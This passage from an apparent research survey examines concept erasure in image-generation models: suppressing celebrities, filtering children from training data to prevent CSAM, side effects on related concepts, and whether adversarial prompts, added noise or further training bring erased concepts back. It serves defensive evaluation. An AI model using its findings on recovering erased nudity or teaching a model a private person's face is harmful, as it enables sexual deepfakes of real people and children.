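Concept erasure can usually stop a model from drawing a targeted celebrity when the prompt names them. It can't protect a private person whom the model has never learned to draw, and nobody has shown that it prevents sexual images of children. The best evidence about children comes from a different safeguard, removing images of children from the training data, which made closed models slightly harder to misuse but gave open models no protection.

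### Two parts that may be lawful on their own

Sexual pictures of real people and of children combine two concepts, unlike nudity in general. US law defines child sexual abuse material (CSAM) as a visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving someone under 18. A model can learn about children from family photographs and about sex from adult pornography, then combine them. Deleting every illegal picture from the training data is therefore necessary but not enough to prevent a model from generating CSAM.

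Suppressing only the combination would do the least damage to lawful pictures, but the methods tested on TwoHamsters mostly failed at this, even with much milder pairs of concepts. *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) lists selective blocking of such combinations among 15 unsolved research problems.

The opposite extreme is to remove people altogether. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, mention an early image model whose developers did this. Attempts to get it to draw anyone failed. Removing people prevents the harm but leaves a model few people would want to use. In practice, developers have to choose whether to suppress identities, children or sexual content.

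### Erasing a hundred celebrities

*MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes mass concept erasure, a method that can suppress many identities at once. Shared names make this difficult because an edit that weakens "Bill" to suppress Bill Clinton also affects Bill Murray.

MACE first suppresses the traces of the name that the surrounding words carry. These traces arise because the text encoder mixes information between the words of a prompt. When Lu and colleagues replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the marker that ends the prompt, the model still drew a puppy. MACE therefore recalculates the cross-attention matrices with a least-squares formula like UCE's, so that the neighbouring words produce the keys and values they would have produced next to a more general word.

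It then turns to the name itself. For each celebrity, the original model generates eight pictures, and another program marks the region $M$ that shows the person. A LoRA learns to reduce the attention $A$ between that region and the name:

$$\min \sum_{i \in S} \sum_{l} \lVert A^{i}_{t,l} \odot M \rVert_F^2$$

Here $S$ is the set of words in the name, $l$ is the layer and $t$ is the noise level. The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of the two grids, so attention outside the marked region doesn't count. Training concentrates on the later, less noisy steps because changes made in the early steps would also affect images of other people. In those early steps, every portrait is a vague face that could become anyone.

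Finally, MACE merges the LoRAs with another least-squares calculation. This finds one set of matrices that processes each name as that name's own LoRA would, while changing the output for ordinary captions as little as possible.

For their main test, Lu and colleagues picked 200 celebrities whom an automatic detector recognised reliably in pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They erased 100 and tried to preserve the other 100. They also tested incomplete versions of the method:

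| Version | Erased celebrities still recognised | Other celebrities still recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 96.5% | 93.9% |
| Edit to the neighbouring words only | 67.8% | 85.1% |
| With LoRAs, merged by a weighted sum | 0.1% | 32.2% |
| With LoRAs, merged by calculation | 18.7% | 61.8% |
| Full method, with training focused on later steps | 4.3% | 84.6% |

The weighted sum erased almost every target, but it also made about two thirds of the other celebrities unrecognisable. The full method is a much better compromise, but 4.3% is a rate per picture, and users can try again. If every picture had that chance of being recognisable, about 70 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one recognisable portrait. The failures may well cluster around a few names, which would make those celebrities much less safe than this suggests and the others safer.

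Lu and colleagues also found that the balance between erasing and preserving worsened as the list grew from 10 names to 100, and they warn that this could become a problem with thousands of names. Tu and colleagues show that one reason is that the edits also suppress features all people share. As they erased 10, 30 and then 50 celebrities, Stable Diffusion got visibly worse at drawing any person.

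Their remedy is to give all the celebrities one shared LoRA that has almost no effect on the word "person". A LoRA adds the product of two small matrices, $AB$, to a weight matrix. If the rows of $B$ are at right angles to the embedding $h$ of "person", then $Bh = 0$, so $ABh = 0$ whatever the values in $A$. SPEED preserves concepts in a similar way.

They tested a model from which they had erased 30 celebrities, 30 objects and sexual content together. The erased celebrities remained recognisable in 7.5% of pictures, slightly more than MACE's 6.3%, but 100 other celebrities remained recognisable in 83.4%, compared with 78.5% for MACE. On the I2P prompts, NudeNet found 121 exposed body parts, compared with 158 for MACE. But these are separate counts of faces and nudity, so they don't show how often the edited model would produce a sexual picture of a particular person.

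### People the model has never seen

To suppress a person's likeness, MACE needs their name and pictures that the model generates from that name. If the model has never learned what a particular woman looks like, adding her name to the list of names to suppress achieves nothing. Someone who wants a fake nude of her supplies a photograph of her. Thiel (2023) notes in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that image models can turn an innocent picture of a clothed person into an explicit one.

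Creţu and colleagues tested how easily a model can learn a person's likeness, using harmless portraits of three child actors who became famous after the training data was collected. The models could not draw the children by name until they were briefly trained further on a few public photographs of each child. Five raters saw no significant difference in likeness between models trained on all the data and models trained on data filtered to remove children. With only three children and five raters, the test could have missed a small difference, but it shows that a developer's choice of training data does not necessarily stop a user from adding a new face.

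Most victims are probably private individuals. According to *Protect your AI model from misuse* (2025), a guide from the child safety organisation Thorn, 1 in 17 teenagers say they have been victims of deepfake nudes, and 1 in 8 know someone who has been targeted. These figures are self-reported, but they imply far more victims than a list of celebrities could cover.

People can alter their photographs with tools similar to Glaze before posting them, but Kale and colleagues point out that steps as simple as enlarging the image can defeat this protection. A developer who wants to protect private people therefore has to suppress sexual content for everyone, including adults who want lawful nudes. The failure rates reported for nudity also become harder to accept, because a single convincing fake can do lasting harm to the person it shows, whereas an unintended nude of nobody in particular may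 only embarrass a user.

### The Stanford and Thorn reports

In June 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn reported that people were already using open image models to produce child sexual abuse material (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, 2023, *Generative ML and CSAM*). Advances in image generation had also made adult content more realistic, and the researchers expected images indistinguishable from photographs to become common very soon.

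At that point they assumed that the models were combining children with adult sexual content. In December, Thiel reported a second possible source. He searched LAION-5B, the collection of billions of images that Stable Diffusion's training data came from, and found many hundreds of instances of known CSAM and new candidates that outside organisations later verified. According to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023), a Stability AI spokesperson replied that the company had filtered the data before training.

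The discovery of these images was reason enough to clean the dataset, since each one records the abuse of a real child. It is weaker evidence of how the models became able to generate such material. Several hundred pictures among billions may have contributed, but a model trained on both images of children and sexual images of adults could combine the two without them.

*Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), which Thorn wrote with All Tech Is Human and companies including Stability AI and Hugging Face, tells developers to detect, remove and report CSAM in their training data. It also asks developers of open models to make their best efforts to keep depictions of children out of any dataset that contains adult sexual content. It rates the impact of this separation as "significant" and expects it to hinder both direct misuse and misuse after further training. Creţu and colleagues report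 that companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow the recommendations.

Developers can separate pornography from children by removing either one from the training data. Stability AI removed pornography for Stable Diffusion 2.0, but the model still produced some nudity. Creţu and colleagues tested removing images of children instead.

### How well does filtering out children work?

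They chose children because "person under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct", but children were still hard to detect. They compared more than 20 automatic methods on two sets of captioned pictures labelled by hand. The best method, which used both picture and caption, found 93.9% of the pictures with children but wrongly flagged 35% of those without. In a dataset of billions, a 6% miss rate leaves millions of pictures of children.

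The researchers then trained models with the design of Stable Diffusion 1 from scratch, with and without filtering, on two datasets of 2.3 million and 34.3 million images. They estimate that filtering left about 9,800 pictures of children in the smaller dataset and about 519,000 in the larger one, where the same filter caught only 87%.

They could not lawfully test the models on CSAM, so they used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. This also joins two concepts, and glasses, like nudity, can affect whether a viewer recognises the person as a child. Paid raters judged the pictures. If a share $r$ of pictures shows the combination, the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of success is the smallest $n$ for which

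$$1-(1-r)^n \ge 0.95$$

The filtered models needed 12 attempts with the smaller dataset and 9 with the larger one. These counts imply that more than a fifth of the pictures still showed a child with glasses. Filtering did make raters much less confident that the pictures showed such a child, and the children looked about seven years older on average. But a dozen attempts take little time, and Creţu and colleagues argue that this would not deter offenders, who already take serious legal risks.

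Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further. After the researchers did this with 1,000 ordinary pictures of children, the filtered model needed one more attempt than the unfiltered model with the smaller dataset and no more with the larger one. They conclude that filtering offers limited protection for closed models and none for open ones. These tests therefore give little support to Thorn's expectation that separation would also hinder misuse after further training.

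A better detector would not solve this. To imitate perfect filtering, Creţu and colleagues used a Pokémon character that did not exist when Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. The model could not draw the character from its name or from descriptions. After further training on 200 pictures of it, the model drew the character wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts. The character is a cartoon cat, which is very different from a child, but the result supports Mostaque's point that users can train missing content back into a model.

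The figures may not carry over to commercial models, which learn from far more data. The researchers expect filtering to work less well there, because more pictures of children would slip through and larger models combine concepts better. Filtering may still help as one safeguard among several. A company that runs its own service can monitor requests and suspend a user after a few suspicious ones, so it has another chance to intervene each time the user has to try again.

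### The cost to harmless pictures

A child wearing glasses is an innocent subject, so every picture that the filter prevented in this test was also the loss of a legitimate picture. A model that draws children badly is less useful for picture books, school websites or vaccination leaflets, and one that makes children look seven years older may be useless for them.

Filtering also affected other subjects. The filter for the smaller dataset discarded 27% of all images, although only about 7% showed children. On the larger dataset, which contained only pictures with faces, filtering made the model worse at generating playgrounds, probably because most of the people photographed there are children. Prompts for a woman or a mother produced fewer young women. The researchers also noticed more mothers with head coverings, though they did not test this systematically. A standard measure of overall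 image quality mostly did not reflect these changes.

Removing adult content, rather than all depictions of children, preserves harmless pictures of children. This is a strong argument for that choice in a general-purpose model, even though sexual content is harder to define.

### What the law lets researchers test

Researchers test for most unsafe content by prompting the edited model and counting the failures, but doing this for CSAM could be a crime. Kale and colleagues note that deliberately generating such images is illegal, and that restrictions on access have prevented a standard test set. Most American institutions are not allowed to view CSAM even to verify it, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Researchers therefore compare digital fingerprints of files with those of known images, which was one of Thiel's methods for LAION-5B. This method cannot identify newly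 generated images.

Creţu and colleagues write that laws around the world already criminalise photorealistic CSAM that reproduces the likeness of a real child, while the treatment of drawings and other fictional pictures varies between countries. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) examines the liability of people responsible for models, including independent developers and researchers. That liability may depend on the type of image, the model's intended purpose and the content moderation policies, so researchers can't assume that good intentions are a defence.

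These limits also affect the design of safeguards. MACE requires the original model to generate pictures of each target, and ESD requires it to partly generate them, so neither can be used when the target is illegal to produce. UCE needs only words, but for such a target a developer could not check directly whether the edit had worked. Kale and colleagues describe a similar obstacle for methods that make a model resist harmful further training, many of which require training on the material they are meant to block.

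Thorn suggests an indirect test in which the developer checks separately whether a model can produce adult sexual content and whether it can produce realistic children. If the model does both well and is good at combining concepts in general, the developer should assume it may also be able to produce CSAM. This is a sensible warning sign, but it cannot measure a safeguard that targets only the combination, because the test would still flag a model whose safeguard worked perfectly.

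Researchers can use stand-ins such as glasses to measure a combination, but nobody can check how closely the results match those for the real material. The glasses test also covers only pictures with visible faces. Creţu and colleagues add that it is unclear how difficult misuse must become before offenders give up on a model, since that depends on which pictures offenders would find useful. They suggest interviewing experienced law enforcement officers because research with offenders would raise ethical and practical problems.

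## What else does a model lose when a concept is erased?

Erasing a concept usually makes a model worse at drawing similar things, and sometimes at drawing largely unrelated ones. The scores in most papers barely reflect this damage. Newer methods do less harm, but in hard tests, such as erasing one dog breed while keeping the others, even the best lose a fifth to a quarter of what they should preserve.

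### More thorough erasure costs more

In their test with ten everyday objects, Gandikota and colleagues found that ESD-u cut a classifier's success rate from 78.2% to 12.6% on the erased object, but also from 78.2% to 63.2% on the other nine. These are averages, and results for single objects varied widely:

| Erased object | Recognition of the erased object | Recognition of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
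| French horn | 99.6% → 0.4% | 75.8% → 49.4% |
| Garbage truck | 85.4% → 10.4% | 77.4% → 51.5% |
| Golf ball | 97.4% → 5.8% | 76.1% → 65.6% |
| Church | 73.8% → 54.2% | 78.7% → 71.6% |

The French horn disappeared most completely and its removal did the most damage, while the church mostly survived and its removal did the least. But the golf ball disappeared almost as completely as the French horn with less than half the damage, so the damage depends on the object as well as on how completely it disappears.

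Varying the strength setting $\eta$ shows the trade-off more directly, because the rest of the edit stays the same. Gandikota and colleagues erased nudity at three strengths, then used each model to generate 1,000 pictures of each of the ten objects. At $\eta = 1$, the edit removed 83% of nudity and reduced the classifier's accuracy on the objects by 7%. At $\eta = 3$, the figures were 88% and 14%, and at $\eta = 10$ they were 92% and 34%. On the 4,703 I2P prompts, raising $\eta$ from 3 to 10 would prevent only about 32 more pictures with nudity, while the loss of accuracy on objects such as churches and golf balls more than doubled. None of these objects resembles a naked body, but ESD-u changes layers that contribute to every picture.

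### Neighbours, sub-types and stray adjectives

In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested six methods (UCE, RECE, MACE, SPM, ESD and AdvUnlearn) on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They sorted 79 COCO objects into 11 parent classes, such as vehicles and food. They then combined each object with sizes, colours and materials to make 64 prompts, such as "a small red wooden car", for a total of 5,056. Each model generated four images per prompt, and the researchers used CLIP and three vision-language models to check what the images showed. The figures below come from CLIP; the other three gave similar results for neighbours and adjectives.

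When asked for things that erasure should have spared, the original model drew them in 92% of pictures. The edited models drew them in between 53% (SPM) and 67% (UCE) of pictures, and did worst on the things closest to the target. For example, after the researchers erased "blue couch", the edited models could no longer draw a blue chair. After they erased "red car", a request for a red bus produced a white one.

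Sub-types had the opposite problem, because they often survived when the parent concept was erased. Erasing "vehicle" stopped the model from responding to that word, but prompts for cars, bicycles and other vehicles still produced vehicles 92% to 95% of the time, compared with 96% before. A model without "food" still drew a large pizza. In seven of the 11 parent classes, at least 80% of prompts for sub-types still worked with every erasure method the researchers used. (The paper's text gives eight, but its results show seven.) A developer who erases "weapon" therefore can't assume that the model will stop drawing rifles.

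In both errors, the edits mainly affect prompts whose text embeddings are close to the target's, whether or not those prompts belong to the target concept. For example, "blue chair" is close to "blue couch", while "pizza" is some way from "food".

Adjectives can also move to the wrong object. Saha and colleagues erased "couch" and asked for a blue couch and a potted plant, and the model drew two blue potted plants. In another case, a request for a wooden bench and a bird produced a wooden bird. The unedited model gave the second object the first one's attribute in 35% of pictures, and after editing this rose to between 52% (UCE) and 61% (SPM). Maps of the model's attention showed the influence of "wooden" moving from the bench to the bird. This fits Tang and colleagues' earlier finding that adjectives affect areas far beyond the objects they describe. The edit suppresses the noun, but the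 adjective is still in the prompt and can influence whatever else is in the picture. *Erasure or Erosion?* (2026) warns that edits can disturb the arrangement of objects in a scene for similar reasons.

### Seven methods on 33 concepts

The tests by Saha and colleagues cover only objects, which few developers would want to erase. The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark (HUB), from Moon and colleagues, has about 16,000 prompts for each of 33 targets that are more realistic: ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten pieces of intellectual property such as Mickey Mouse, and three kinds of unsafe content.

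HUB measures six things:

- how often the target still appears, and how good the pictures look
- how well pictures match their prompts, including the rest of a prompt that names the target
- whether related concepts survive
- whether the edit also works in Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese
- whether it withstands adversarial prompts
- how much computing it needs

To test related concepts, Moon and colleagues took the 100 dictionary words closest to each target according to CLIP, generated ten pictures for each word, and counted how many matched the word.

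They compared seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Two are new to this report. Receler trains a small add-on module using adversarial prompts, and Selective Amnesia adapts a technique for teaching a network new tasks without losing old ones. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of pictures that still showed the target, which should be low. The second is the percentage that correctly showed a related concept, which should stay close to the unedited model's.

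| Method | Celebrities | Styles | Intellectual property | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 63 / 48 | 64 / 70 | 68 / 58 | 65 / 61 |
| UCE | 0 / 37 | 36 / 70 | 3 / 50 | 60 / 57 |
| Kumari and colleagues' method | 2 / 43 | 41 / 68 | 33 / 55 | 44 / 45 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 1 / 38 | 21 / 56 | 35 / 53 | 34 / 54 |
| Receler | 1 / 23 | 4 / 34 | 3 / 37 | 27 / 33 |
| MACE | 0 / 24 | 20 / 47 | 5 / 38 | 34 / 13 |
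| ESD | 9 / 20 | 10 / 38 | 5 / 33 | 34 / 12 |
| Selective Amnesia | 0 / 10 | 20 / 13 | 16 / 20 | 33 / 10 |

UCE is the best choice for celebrities and intellectual property because it suppresses nearly every target and keeps most related concepts. But when it is used to erase a style, the style still appears in more than a third of the pictures, and it has almost no effect on unsafe content. Receler is the best at suppressing styles and unsafe content but loses about half of the related concepts. No method cut unsafe content below 27%, and ESD, MACE and Selective Amnesia destroyed most related concepts without reaching that level.

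Moon and colleagues also ranked the methods on nine tasks and averaged the ranks. UCE came first with an average of 2.8, followed by Receler (3.3), Safe Latent Diffusion and Kumari and colleagues' method (both 3.7), ESD (4.0), MACE (4.9) and Selective Amnesia (5.7). The average gives computing time the same weight as suppression, which helps UCE. Its overall rank is therefore a poor reason to choose it if a developer mainly wants to suppress nudity.

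Erasing a concept can damage a model's pictures of things that users would hardly connect with it. The unedited model drew a recognisable banana in eight of ten pictures. After Moon and colleagues erased Pikachu, a yellow cartoon character, the ESD model did so in two and the Receler model in one, while the MACE model drew bananas in the wrong colour. The Receler model also drew a yellow bird in only one of ten pictures, down from ten.

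### Why FID and CLIP scores miss the damage

After MACE erased celebrities in HUB, the model drew related concepts only half as often, yet its FID on COCO captions improved slightly, from 13.20 to 12.98. FID can miss this kind of loss because it averages over large batches, and few COCO captions include concepts closely related to any erased one.

CLIP scores for COCO captions can also miss damage to other concepts. In *Beyond Text Prompts*, Li and colleagues erased "gun" with five earlier methods, and all five edited models had CLIP scores between 0.302 and 0.312. But the models differed in how often they could still draw a camera. The unedited model succeeded in 93% of pictures, UCE in 87% and ESD in 68%. Co-Erasing, which learns from pictures of the target as well as text, succeeded in 40%, although its CLIP score was slightly higher than ESD's. Li and colleagues think that training on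 pictures can also suppress things with a similar shape or pose. Erasing "tench" also cut success with goldfish, from 98% to 76% with ESD, 60% with UCE and 48% with Co-Erasing.

FID and CLIP scores on COCO can also fail to reflect improvements. In *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, the full method kept 73% accuracy on concepts from the same domain as the erased ones, compared with 61% for a version without its main components. The two versions' FID and CLIP scores each differed by only about one point.

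Choosing more relevant prompts helps only if the score can distinguish similar concepts. In *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) erased one dog breed or flower at a time and tested the others. After one method, AdaVD, erased the Chesapeake Bay retriever, a classifier recognised the other breeds only 61% as often as in the unedited model's pictures. Yet the CLIP score rose from 34.97 to 35.03, probably because a picture of the wrong breed still shows a dog and so scores nearly as high as one of the right breed.

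In *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025), 11 participants compared pairs of pictures of things that nobody had tried to erase, one from the original model and one from an edited model. They preferred the original's pictures for overall quality and saw fewer distortions in them, even when the edited model came from UCE, which had preserved related concepts best in the automatic tests. The group was small and came from the researchers' own institution, but its judgment agrees with the automatic measures of distortion. A paper that reports only FID and CLIP on COCO therefore gives little evidence that a method spares other concepts. It would give stronger evidence by naming the concepts most closely related to the target and testing whether a classifier or a person still recognises them in the edited model's pictures.

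### Listing what to preserve

In methods like UCE, a preserve list protects other concepts but weakens the erasure of the target. Amara and colleagues saw this when they erased "cat" and added similar animals, such as the tiger and the panther, to the list one at a time. Pictures of the big cats improved, though some distortions remained, and the model gradually began to produce cats again. Listing unrelated things, such as a house or a boat, did not prevent the distortions. The researchers show this only with example pictures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

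Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, try to avoid the conflict by erasing only what distinguishes the target from the listed concepts. Their method, CARE, builds on AdaVD, which works on the values in the cross-attention layers during generation. From each word's value $v$, AdaVD subtracts the part that points in the direction of the target's value $t$:

$$v' = v - \frac{\langle t, v \rangle}{\langle t, t \rangle}\,t$$

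CARE uses the same formula but replaces $t$ with a different direction:

$$d = \left(\tfrac{1}{M}B^TB + \gamma I\right)^{-1} t$$

The rows of $B$ are the values of the $M$ concepts to keep. The direction $d$ gives little weight to what those concepts share with the target, and a smaller $\gamma$ protects the kept concepts more.

Suppose values have two numbers, where the first stands for cartoons in general and the second for Snoopy in particular. Snoopy's value is (1, 1) and Mickey Mouse's is (2, 0). If AdaVD erases Snoopy, Mickey's value changes to (1, −1), so he loses half of what makes him a cartoon. With Mickey on the list and $\gamma = 0.5$, CARE's direction is about (0.22, 2), and Mickey's value changes only to about (1.98, −0.22). Snoopy's becomes about (0.88, −0.10), which is still a cartoon but no longer Snoopy. (Both methods also weaken the edit for words that are unlike the target,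 which this example leaves out.)

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, CARE erased Snoopy slightly better than AdaVD, with a CLIP score of 19.42 against 20.28 (lower is better). It also changed Mickey less, with an FID of 4.43 against 5.72 for AdaVD and 118 for MACE. But when Upman and colleagues erased Snoopy and Mickey together, CARE erased Mickey less thoroughly than AdaVD, with a CLIP score of 22.55 against 19.93. So CARE still had a trade-off between erasing and preserving concepts when it had to erase several similar characters.

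### Choosing a closer replacement

The choice of anchor concept also affects the damage. Bui and colleagues had the best results when the anchor was closely related to the target but clearly different from it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in the 2026 version of *SELECT*, reached a similar conclusion after testing five kinds of anchors on ten concepts. Anchors that overlapped with the target left too much of it in place, while remote ones did the most harm to other concepts. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* plausibly attributes this harm to the large weight changes needed to move a concept a long way, since other concepts depend on the same weights.

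SELECT automates the choice. A language model suggests siblings of the target, which are things in the same category that can't be the target. SELECT discards those that bring up the same associations, such as "wound" and "stain" for blood, and picks the sibling that reads most naturally in the target's place. The best of the remaining siblings go on the preserve list.

Zhang and colleagues used SELECT with SPEED to erase nine objects. A classifier still recognised the erased object in 0.5% of pictures, compared with 36% when the anchor was a general word such as "sky". Recognition of neighbouring concepts rose only from 91.6% to 92.5%, so nearly all of the gain was in suppression. With MACE, SELECT reduced recognition of erased celebrities from 2.5% to 1.6%, but the paper's combined score implies that recognition of celebrities who were not erased fell from about 79% to 77%.

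Amara and colleagues had less success with anchors. They replaced Van Gogh with "Post-Impressionism" and Grumpy Cat with "Internet meme", but this did not consistently improve the quality of other pictures. Their result doesn't contradict the others, because both anchors are categories that include the target, not siblings of it.

### Editing only part of the picture

Another approach limits the edit to the region where the target appears. GLoCE does this with a small add-on that activates only when it detects the target. This protects the background, but a prompt for a dog similar to the target can also activate the add-on. Shi and colleagues therefore developed NLCE, which also protects similar concepts. It weakens the target's direction in the cross-attention layers while strengthening those of similar concepts. It then uses the attention maps to find regions where traces of the target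 remain, and sets the model's internal features there to zero.

The table gives recognition rates after erasing a flower and a dog breed, again on a scale where the unedited model scores 100%.

| Method | Camellia (erased) | Other flowers | Chesapeake Bay retriever (erased) | Other breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 32% | 58% | 4% | 49% |
| RECE | 0% | 70% | 0% | 61% |
| GLoCE | 92% | 79% | 84% | 74% |
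| NLCE | 12% | 84% | 16% | 79% |

GLoCE preserved neighbouring concepts fairly well here, but mainly because it hardly erased the targets. NLCE best balanced erasing the targets with preserving their neighbours, though RECE erased both targets more completely. NLCE and CARE both intervene during generation, so they mainly suit companies that run their own service.

### When the requests keep coming

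Most of these tests erase one concept or a few, but a developer who honours opt-out requests would have to keep erasing. After 300 erasures with UCE, Gandikota and colleagues saw changes in the styles of artists they had neither erased nor preserved. After 1,000, pictures began to lose artistic nuance.

Erasing concepts one after another adds to the damage, because each edit can disturb the results of earlier ones. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) tested this by erasing 100 celebrities in succession. Without special protection, a detector recognised the remaining celebrities in only 54.4% of pictures. The paper's two corrections raised this to 65.9%, but recognition of the erased celebrities also rose, from 0.3% to 3.5%. The corrections improved ordinary pictures more, lowering FID on COCO from 107.2 to 46.2.

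Erasing related targets together may reduce the distortion of similar concepts. When Amara and colleagues erased an object together with its synonyms, pictures of similar things scored 78.3% on a measure of freedom from distortion, compared with 71.9% when they erased the object alone. When they added unrelated targets instead, the score was 71.4%. A developer with a backlog of requests could therefore try to process similar ones together, but people would remain unprotected while their requests waited for a suitable group.

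## Is an erased concept gone or only hidden?

Most edits hide a concept without removing it. Since 2025, several research groups have brought back erased objects, and often nudity, in a large share of pictures without changing the edited weights. Some of their tests partly supply the concept, so they can overstate how much of it remains in the model. But no method has passed all the tests without seriously damaging the rest of the model. How much this matters depends on who might try to bring the concept back.

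### Avoiding a concept or losing it

If an edited model generates a harbour when prompted for "a photo of a church", it may still be able to generate churches. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues point out in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) that a diffusion model also generates a coherent image when the prompt is gibberish. The harbour could therefore appear either because the model can no longer generate churches or because the word "church" no longer prompts it to.

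Bayes' rule helps to separate the two possibilities:

$$P(x \mid c) \propto P(x)\,P(c \mid x)$$

Here $P(x)$ is how probable a picture is without any prompt, and $P(c \mid x)$ is how well the concept fits it. An edit that works by avoidance interferes with $P(c \mid x)$. The word "church" no longer guides the model towards churches, but pictures of churches are as probable as before. An edit that works by removal lowers $P(x)$ for every picture of a church, ideally to zero. The word still guides the model towards churches, but the model ends up drawing the nearest thing it still can.

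If erasure only teaches a model to avoid churches when the prompt names them, other cues should still produce churches, and images of similar buildings should be mostly unaffected. If erasure removes the concept, no cue should bring churches back, but images of chapels and castles may also get worse because these buildings share features with churches.

### Seven methods, thirteen concepts

Lu and colleagues tested these predictions on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ten objects, such as a church and a golf ball, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. They generated over 100,000 pictures. Four of their seven erasure methods were UCE, RECE and the two versions of ESD. A fifth, gradient ascent, trains the model to do worse on pictures of the target, much like an approach Kumari and colleagues had tried and given up. The task vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the target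 better, then changes the original weights in the opposite direction. The last method, STEREO, searches for weak points before it erases the target.

The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the concept. For the second column, the inputs came from an automated search for ones that would bring the erased concept back. For the third, the original model ran the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model ran the rest.

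| Method | Erased concept, plain prompt | Erased concept, after a search | Erased concept, picture begun by the original | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
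| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

All seven methods appear to work with plain prompts, but their results differ under the search. With UCE and ESD-x, which change only cross-attention, the concept reappeared in about two thirds or more of the pictures, as the avoidance explanation predicts. ESD-u, which changes the other layers, suppressed the concept better, although it still appeared in nearly a third of the pictures.

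Examples of the target guide the search, so it could be creating the concept instead of finding it. If that were the whole explanation, the search should have worked about equally well on every model, but it almost never worked after gradient ascent. That model is also worse at drawing in general, but not by enough to explain the gap. STEREO's accuracy on unrelated concepts is about 70% of UCE's. If the search's success rate fell by the same proportion, it would drop from 71% on UCE to about 50% on STEREO, but it was 6%.

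In another test, Lu and colleagues avoided the objection by adding extra random noise, which contains no information about the target, at each step. They kept the best of several attempts. The concept came back in 22% of pictures after UCE, 31% after ESD-x and 28% after ESD-u, but in only 1% after STEREO. Keeping the best attempt inflates these rates compared with those for plain prompts, but whatever came back must have come from the edited model. In some cases, adding noise recovered a church from a model that had withstood the searches.

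The picture-completion test is harder to interpret because the original model has already laid out part of the picture after ten steps. After five steps, STEREO's rate was only 3%, while UCE's was 43%. In a related test, the edited model filled in a masked part of an existing picture. The task vector model restored recognisable parts of *The Starry Night*, even though it had resisted the search well. The classifier's scores are not very informative here because they were based on the whole picture, including the unmasked part.

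Lu and colleagues also examined what each model generated in place of the target as they strengthened the edit. Gradient ascent and the task vector method tended to produce one consistent replacement, as expected if the concept had been removed, while ESD produced varied images. This is the weakest of their tests, because a method with a fixed anchor concept chosen by its developer would also produce a consistent replacement.

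Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance. The evidence is strong for UCE, ESD-x and RECE. STEREO and the task vector method are harder to classify because they passed some tests and did noticeably worse on others. The study covers only objects and painters, so it doesn't show whether erased nudity or violence is gone or only hidden.

### What it costs to resist a search

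In *STEREO*, Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) distinguish ordinary erasure, which has to withstand natural prompts and simple paraphrases, from robust erasure, which has to withstand inputs designed to bring the concept back. Earlier robust methods rely on adversarial training alone. Each round adds another input to suppress, which degrades the rest of the model.

STEREO also trains this way at first, but only to collect a list of weak points. The model that comes out of this stage is robust and badly damaged, so the developer throws it away. Then the developer goes back to the original model and erases the concept once, using the whole list. In simplified form, the training target is

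$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t) + g_{\text{anchor}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} g_i$$

Here $\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t)$ is the original model's prediction without a prompt, $g_{\text{anchor}}$ is the direction towards an anchor prompt, and each $g_i$ is the direction towards one of the $K$ inputs on the list. The anchor for erasing parachutes might be "parachute in the sky". Adding the anchor's direction and subtracting the ones for parachutes leaves mostly sky. Srivatsan and colleagues average the subtracted directions so that a long list doesn't outweigh the anchor.

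*STEREO* reports that its method largely preserves the model's usefulness, but in the table above it scores 53% accuracy on unrelated concepts, against 75% for UCE. *SuMa* (2025) also finds that STEREO resists recovery but lowers image quality. *SuMa* instead maps the target onto something close to it, such as a garbage truck onto a semi-trailer truck, and reports similar robustness with better images, though only for narrow concepts. *AEGIS* also reports fewer recoveries, with image scores that stay level or improve. Those scores are FID and CLIP, which often miss damage to related concepts, so it is too early to say that either method avoids the trade-off.

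### Looking for a concept inside the model

The tests so far judge a model by its pictures. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, November 2026) also compares what happens inside the original and edited models. Its method, SAE-Audit, uses sparse autoencoders, which SAeUron also uses to suppress concepts. It identifies internal features that respond to a concept in the original model and respond less after the edit. Without changing the prompt or weights, the researchers then add a fixed signal, computed from the original model's responses, to the edited model's activations and check whether the concept returns.

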